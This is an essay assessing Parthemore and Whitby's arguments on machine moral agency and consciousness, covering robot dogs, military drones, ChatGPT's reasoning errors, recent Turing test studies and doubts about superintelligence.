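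The argument starts with intentional action, which requires an agent to have beliefs, desires and intentions. These often come with no feeling. For example, a woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything.

Moral concepts are harder because many of them involve pain. Semler points out that people also have a concept of pain that they apply to others, whose pain they do not feel. An agent with only this concept could know that pain is bad, that those in pain want it to stop, and how pain affects what they do. This knowledge would be enough for the agent to know what it owed them. Semler also requires that a thinker who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Parthemore and Whitby appeal to the same requirement, which comes from the philosopher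 Gareth Evans. The two sides largely agree about what a concept must let an agent do, but disagree about whether the agent has to feel anything.

An agent must also respond to moral reasons. Suppose a man can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slow one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice that the quick route would injure someone, count that against it, and be ready to choose differently if the facts change. Feelings often help people do this, but Semler sees no step that requires them, and notes that fear and self-interest often lead people astray.

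For the remaining requirement, moral understanding, Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and reaching a conclusion about a similar case. Semler then imagines that someone has been harmed by a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences. The zombie can explain why the act was wrong, and it offers compensation. Semler doubts that its lack of feeling should stop anyone from holding it responsible.

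This last part of the case is the weakest, as Semler partly concedes. Most of the examples involve people who lack one particular experience, such as a man who has never been a refugee. But these people have felt other things, and a little experience of suffering may let them understand the rest. The claim is also partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler falls back on the argument that those who think consciousness is required must now explain why feeling is necessary, whereas Parthemore and Whitby put the burden of proof on whoever denies their conditions.

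Parthemore and Whitby state in *The Machine Question* that consciousness is one of their requirements for moral agency, though Semler lists them among the writers who seem to presuppose it implicitly. They don't make clear which kind of consciousness they mean. If they meant only access consciousness, they would not disagree with Semler. But they open the paper by asking which "cognitive and phenomenological capacities" a moral agent needs, so they probably mean feeling as well.

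Parthemore and Whitby's best reply would draw on the condition that a moral agent must be alive. They could say that Semler's robot has plenty of information about right and wrong, but none of it matters to the robot. Semler would answer that an unconscious agent can still want others to be well off. Parthemore and Whitby could then ask whose want this is if a designer put it there. That is a good question about some robots, but it doesn't help with the zombie, which had no designer, is as alive as any human, and meets every condition except the one in dispute.

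Functionalists of the kind Parthemore knew at Sussex might deny that a zombie is possible, since they think whatever works exactly like a conscious mind is one. That would preserve the link between concepts and consciousness, but consciousness would no longer be a separate requirement, because an artefact that met all the others would automatically be conscious. So far, Semler has the stronger argument about concepts and reasons, and the argument about understanding is still open.

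In *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, Behdadi (2024) defines moral agency as competence to take part in the practices by which people hold one another responsible, such as blame and criticism, and would move the discussion away from inner capacities altogether. This definition makes it easier for animals and AI systems to qualify. Behdadi also thinks people should weigh the consequences before extending or withholding the status of moral agent.

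Parthemore and Whitby can accept some of this, since they too say that moral agency depends on a community and on shared signs. But they hold that people can treat something as responsible when it isn't. On their view, a practice of blaming machines would be a mistake even if it ran smoothly. They can also answer Behdadi on consequences, because they fear that people will blame machines to excuse themselves.

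### One standard for everyone

That fear motivated the 2023 paper, in which Parthemore and Whitby ask for a single standard, no higher than humans can reach and not much lower. They also widen their definition of a moral agent, who must now be able to take responsibility as well as be held responsible by others.

The change means that a moral agent has to be able to make mistakes, recognise them and learn from them. Sometimes she also has to disobey. Parthemore and Whitby cite William Calley, the American officer who defended his part in the My Lai massacre by saying that he had followed orders. They conclude that giving a machine a list of rules cannot make it a moral agent, because a virtuous person knows when to follow, bend or break a rule.

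Parthemore and Whitby also hold that an agent does right only when its motives, means and consequences are all right together, so no single school of ethics is enough. Adding up benefits is not sufficient. In a story by Ursula K. Le Guin, a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child, and they think something is plainly wrong there. Good intentions aren't sufficient either. They also see no moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, so a strong swimmer who watches someone drown, when she could help at no risk to herself, can't excuse herself by saying she did nothing.

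On Parthemore and Whitby's view, a careful driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars has not acted rightly, even though she couldn't have foreseen it. They also reject the excuse that one chose the lesser of two evils. Like Jean-Paul Sartre, they think there is nearly always another option, which people fail to see or think would require too great a sacrifice. If someone really can't find one, she should admit that she did wrong.

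Humans seem able to meet this standard because a moral agent can always own up to doing wrong, even though nobody can always do right. This idea is more attractive than demanding perfect conduct, and it clearly explains why an agent needs a concept of herself.

Instead of going through the five conditions again in 2023, Parthemore and Whitby argue that present artefacts have no mind, so no consciousness, and so no intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. Without intentionality, they say, artefacts can't make decisions or take responsibility for them. This argument relies on consciousness even more than the earlier papers did. Semler's passport example is directly relevant to it, since the traveller's belief is about Switzerland whether or not she feels anything.

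They ask people to let an artificial agent grow into its responsibilities, as a child does, but because of the chain they deny that time and patience alone could turn any existing artefact into a moral agent. The artificial agents they hope for would have more in common with the lab-grown workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* than with today's rule-following machines.

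## How do these views apply to robot dogs, military robots and ChatGPT?

Parthemore and Whitby applied their five conditions to the machines of 2012 and concluded that none was a moral agent. They also thought that people treat some machines, such as robot dogs, worse than they should, and wrongly blame others, such as military drones. Writing without Whitby in 2023, Parthemore judged ChatGPT no more favorably.

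### Claims of machine consciousness

In 2012, some researchers said they had already given a machine "minimal" consciousness. Parthemore and Whitby's main example is LIDA, a program based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. According to the theory, many unconscious processes compete for attention, and a person becomes conscious of whatever wins and reaches all the others. LIDA imitates this in a repeating cycle. It updates its picture of its situation, selects the part that most needs attention, broadcasts that part to its other processes and then chooses an action. Uma Ramamurthy and Stan Franklin call the broadcast part the contents of consciousness. They add that a LIDA robot with a suitable sense of self might be "close to subjectively conscious".

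Parthemore and Whitby object that researchers switch between talking about building a conscious system and building a model of one. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but it doesn't settle whether LIDA is conscious. If consciousness is this kind of broadcast, a program that broadcasts this way is conscious. Parthemore and Whitby would have to show that the theory is wrong or that LIDA doesn't do what the theory describes.

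They also waver on LIDA. They ask whether it is suitably embodied, alive and equipped with the right concepts, and say the answers are unclear. Yet in their conclusion they reject every claim that an existing system is conscious. Their own standards gave them no reason to hesitate, because they think consciousness requires life, and they knew of no researcher in the field who claimed to have made something alive.

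### Why not kick a robot dog?

Sony made a robot dog called AIBO from 1999 to 2006. Parthemore and Whitby say that kicking an AIBO is immoral in a way that kicking a laptop isn't, although neither machine is a moral agent. They think people should take what they call the **moral stance** toward the AIBO, which means treating it, in a limited way, as if it were a moral agent. They describe this as a moral judgement rather than a scientific one, so nobody has to find out first whether the machine is conscious.

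The judgement depends on how far the AIBO resembles a dog in appearance, behaviour and role. Appearance matters least, since an AIBO doesn't look much like a dog. Behaviour matters more, and role matters most. Sony sold the AIBO as something like a pet, so its owner, or someone else, might reasonably relate to it as people relate to dogs. Parthemore and Whitby add that the kick would be wrong even if it never made anyone more likely to kick a real dog.

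They have good evidence that people respond to machines in this way. In the 1970s people had heartfelt conversations with Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot, and were angry when someone interrupted them. People responded warmly to a robot called Kismet even when they knew the tricks its designers used. Soldiers have grown attached to military robots that look nothing like a person or an animal. But this evidence shows only that people can't help responding, not that they owe the machines anything, just as a person who cries at a film owes nothing to its characters.

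The definition of the moral stance also fits the AIBO example badly. A dog isn't a moral agent on Parthemore and Whitby's account, and kicking dogs is wrong because they are moral patients, not because they are responsible for their actions. "As if it were a moral patient" would describe the AIBO case better.

This doesn't settle whom the kick wrongs. If the AIBO feels nothing, the obvious candidates are its owner and anyone watching, but Parthemore and Whitby think the act is wrong in itself. They need to explain how resemblance alone could make it wrong.

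*Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* (Torrance, 2013) helps place their view. Torrance imagines a robot gardener that shows convincing signs of distress when its owner mistreats it. A realist thinks there is a correct answer to whether the robot is suffering, and that it matters a great deal to how the owner may treat the robot. A social-relationist, such as Mark Coeckelbergh or David Gunkel, thinks there is no answer beyond the attitudes a society comes to adopt.

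Parthemore and Whitby don't fully agree with either side. Like the social-relationists, they base the wrong on how people relate to the machine, not on anything it feels. But they think people often fail to take the moral stance when they should, so they can't accept that social attitudes settle the matter.

Torrance defends realism by pointing out that a society can be wrong in two ways. It might waste resources on the illusory needs of machines that feel nothing, or it might let vast numbers of machines suffer because it assumes they can't. The first danger hardly affects the AIBO, since people give up almost nothing by not kicking one. The second is more serious for Parthemore and Whitby, because a rule based on resemblance doesn't protect a machine that suffers but looks and acts like a filing cabinet. By contrast, when Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel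 behavior" toward its AI models, it was highly uncertain whether the models had moral status, as Business Standard (October 2026) reported in "Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models".

### Who is to blame for a drone?

Parthemore and Whitby worry that people will take the moral stance toward military robots when they shouldn't. Suppose a battlefield robot malfunctions and kills a dozen civilians. They say that the robot is clearly not responsible, but that people are strongly tempted to act as if it were. This makes it harder to see which people are responsible.

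They blame the word "autonomous" for part of the confusion. Philosophers often use it for an agent who understands herself and her reasons, while robot builders may mean only that nobody is directly controlling the machine at that moment. Journalists add to the problem when they write that a drone killed someone, rather than that a soldier used a drone to kill someone. In 2012, at least forty countries were developing military robots, and armies were moving from having a person "in the loop" to having one "on the loop", where the person has less direct control.

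Parthemore and Whitby recommend that people decide, ideally in advance, how to divide responsibility among the operator, the manufacturer, the officers who give the orders and those higher up. This is good advice, though it may seem unfair to hold an officer responsible for a fault that nobody could have foreseen. That objection is weaker if, as they later say of the careful driver, someone can do wrong without being able to foresee the harm. It is weaker still if the officer accepted responsibility for the weapon before using it.

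Torrance shares the concern that blaming machines can hide the responsibility of those who design, order and use them, but also sees a risk that people will one day deny a machine moral credit it deserves. Parthemore and Whitby can accept this, since they think an artificial moral agent is possible, though they oppose trying to build one on a battlefield.

They also say that abusing a battlefield robot is roughly equivalent to abusing a laptop. This is hard to reconcile with the importance they give to a machine's role, because a robot that has worked beside the same soldiers for a year may mean as much to them as an AIBO does to its owner. The difficulty goes away if people separate kindness from blame. A soldier can look after the robot as if it were a comrade and still reject any claim that the robot, rather than its operator, killed a civilian.

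### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Intelligence, super-intelligence, superintelligence++, and ChatGPT* (AISB proceedings, 2023), Parthemore argues that ChatGPT is more like Eliza than unlike it. Eliza looked for patterns in what a user typed and filled in the blanks of a prepared reply. Parthemore thinks much of what ChatGPT does is essentially the same, and that in both cases people mistake fluent writing for understanding.

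The comparison with Eliza poorly describes how ChatGPT works. Weizenbaum wrote Eliza's rules by hand, whereas ChatGPT uses a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text. However, Parthemore's evidence is mostly about ChatGPT's failures, which are now a record of what one product did in the months around its release.

Some of them are convincing. Parthemore gave the GPT-4 version this puzzle, here in plainer English: I am twice as old as you were when I was as old as you are now, and when you are as old as I am now, our ages will add up to 63. Let my age be x and yours y. I was y years old x − y years ago, when you were y − (x − y), or 2y − x. So

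x = 2(2y − x), which gives 3x = 4y.

You will be x years old in x − y years, when I will be 2x − y. So

x + (2x − y) = 63, which gives 3x − y = 63.

Replacing 3x with 4y gives 3y = 63, so you are 21 and I am 28. To check, seven years ago I was 21 and you were 14, which is half my current age. In seven years you will be 28 and I will be 35, which add up to 63.

ChatGPT answered that the speaker was 21 and the other person 31.5. This is impossible, because the speaker was once as old as the other person is now. ChatGPT correctly solved the equations it had written, y = 2(x − y) and (x + y) + (x − y) = 63, but they did not match the puzzle's sentences. When Parthemore pointed out the mistake, ChatGPT acknowledged it, tried again and gave the same answer.

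Parthemore's other logic example doesn't work. Parthemore, a dual American and Swedish national, told ChatGPT that all Americans are liars and asked whether this was true or false. ChatGPT said it was false because it was a hasty generalisation. Parthemore thought ChatGPT had missed a paradox, in which the statement is false if it is true and true if it is false.

Only half of that is right. Suppose a liar is someone who always lies. If all Americans are liars, then Parthemore's statement is a lie, so it can't be true. But if it is false, it follows only that some American sometimes tells the truth, which isn't paradoxical. The statement is therefore false, and ChatGPT gave the right answer for a poor reason.

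In another test, Parthemore asked ChatGPT for a program that would decide who would make a good pastry chef from gender, race and age alone. ChatGPT wrote rules that accepted white women over 30 and anybody under 30, when it should have replied that the task was impossible. (Parthemore's explanation swaps the age groups.) The program also didn't connect these categories to the person being judged, so it would approve everyone.

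Parthemore was equally unimpressed by ChatGPT's fiction. When a friend asked an earlier version for a new ending to *Star Wars*, it had Luke and Leia embrace their bond as brother and sister and then discover that they had a child together. Parthemore thinks examples like this show that ChatGPT doesn't grasp the significance of what it is told. They are good evidence that it failed to do so on those occasions, but a list of errors isn't enough to show that a system understands nothing, since a person who makes a mistake in algebra can still understand families.

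### Did a machine pass Turing's test?

Parthemore also said that no chatbot had passed the Turing test under its original rules, and that there was no reason to think ChatGPT could. In Turing's game, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. Parthemore thinks the two players share a room, know each other's answers and can respond to them.

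Turing suggests a teleprinter "between the two rooms", which fits the idea that the players share a room but doesn't imply that they can read each other's messages. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, say that Turing never specified whether the players could be in contact.

The best-known claim that a machine has passed the Turing test came two years after Parthemore's paper, in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine on a split screen. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked the older program Eliza 23% of the time and GPT-4o, also without a persona, 21%.

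This design meets most of Parthemore's rules, with three players, typed messages, a five-minute limit and a human who is trying to be recognised. But neither the human nor the machine can see the other's conversation, so on Parthemore's strict reading it doesn't count. The games were also short, with a median of eight messages, and Parthemore had complained that an earlier contest left time for only a handful of questions.

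Even so, the result goes against Parthemore on one point. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. Parthemore called this a weak claim and said nobody had met it in 73 years. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona were right only 27% of the time.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was Turing's forecast, not his standard for success. His standard was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. Temtsin and colleagues ran both games with no time limit. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, a close relative of the model Parthemore used, in 36 of 37 games, but correctly told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37. So Parthemore was probably right about the ChatGPT of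 2023. Newer models do better, though: Temtsin and colleagues also report a 15-minute version of Jones and Bergen's experiment in which interrogators who faced GPT-5 with a persona were right only 41% of the time.

A machine might do worse if the human player could read and challenge its answers. Wellyanto and colleagues put all three players in one chat room and had an AI system imitate one of the researchers. His friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, chose the AI over him in 7 of 20 games. With so few games, that result can't be distinguished from guessing, and the friends weren't looking for an AI because they didn't know one was playing. Still, the result gives no sign that a shared conversation exposes a machine at once. Someone could test Parthemore's version properly by repeating Jones and Bergen's experiment in a shared chat room.

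### Three assumptions about superintelligence

Parthemore's doubts about ChatGPT lead to doubts about superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's. Parthemore thinks people who warn about it rely on three assumptions.

People who warn about superintelligent machines assume that we know what intelligence is and how to measure it. Parthemore replies that IQ tests have cultural biases, that geniuses are rarely good at everything, and that a single scale may leave out whatever is hard to count. These are good reasons to distrust claims that a machine is ten times as intelligent as a person, but they are a weaker reply to the warnings, because a machine that could outplan people and break into their computers would be dangerous whatever its IQ.

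Next, they assume that intelligence can exist without life. Parthemore says that every clear case of intelligence so far has been a living thing, and that even the simplest organisms respond to their surroundings in ways that existing AI does not. Anyone who believes in lifeless intelligence should therefore explain what it would look like.

Finally, they assume that people know in principle how to build a mind like a human one. Parthemore thinks they reason that computers already beat people at many tasks and so could match people at every task. As Parthemore says, this doesn't follow. The successes may only show that those tasks needed less intelligence than people had thought.

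Parthemore suspects that today's computers lack the kind of formal system, or set of mechanical rules for handling symbols, that the human mind follows. That system would be sensitive to context and far more expressive than the ones behind today's computers. People can hold beliefs that seem to conflict and still reason sensibly, whereas in standard logic a single contradiction lets one prove anything. Parthemore would label each statement with its context, so that it could be true in one context and false in another. For example, 2 + 3 = 10 is true in base 5 but false in base 6 and above, where the sum is written as 5.

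But ordinary logic already allows such labels, and a programmer can store the base along with the number. An ordinary computer can follow any set of mechanical rules if it has enough time and memory. If Parthemore is right that a formal system describes the mind, the difficulty is finding its rules, which existing kinds of computer could then run.

Parthemore also doubts that superintelligence deserves more attention than climate change, mass extinction and other environmental damage, which scientists are fairly certain are already happening. Parthemore sets this point aside without arguing for it. Being fairly certain of environmental damage is a strong reason to act on it, but it isn't evidence of how large or small the danger from superintelligence is.

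### Performance, understanding and life

In 2023 Parthemore called ChatGPT and similar systems expensive toys that fell far short of human standards. AI has since done far more than Parthemore expected. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was, roughly, that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape, even in a high dimension. Sophie Huiberts calls it one of the two big open problems in optimization in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026). The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof.

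Parthemore's claims about what such systems can do are therefore out of date. The claims about life and understanding are not refuted in the same way, since Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether its author understood it. Parthemore could say that even this problem turned out not to require understanding, but each such answer leaves less for understanding to explain. In the same paper, Parthemore cites Whitby's complaint about people who keep redefining intelligence in this way.

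Parthemore learned functionalism at Sussex and still describes it with evident sympathy. This makes the question harder to answer, because functionalists judge an agent by its sustained behaviour. Parthemore contrasts this view with that of the philosopher John Searle, who thinks one could look inside a system, see that nothing there could produce intelligence and dismiss its behaviour. Yet Parthemore also faults ChatGPT for being little more than associative learning, which is a complaint about what is inside. This did little harm to Parthemore's case in 2023, when ChatGPT's behaviour was often bad too. As the behaviour improves, Parthemore has to rely more on the kind of argument that functionalists reject in Searle.

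The demand for life raises the same problem. The 2023 paper ties intelligence itself to life, so Parthemore can't consistently reply that only moral agency requires life and that a lifeless machine might still be intelligent. A better reply would be that only a living thing could keep up the right behaviour for long enough, because only a living thing has to maintain itself in a changing world. The demand for life would then be a prediction about which machines will succeed, and a lifeless machine that dealt with people as a human does for many years would prove it wrong.
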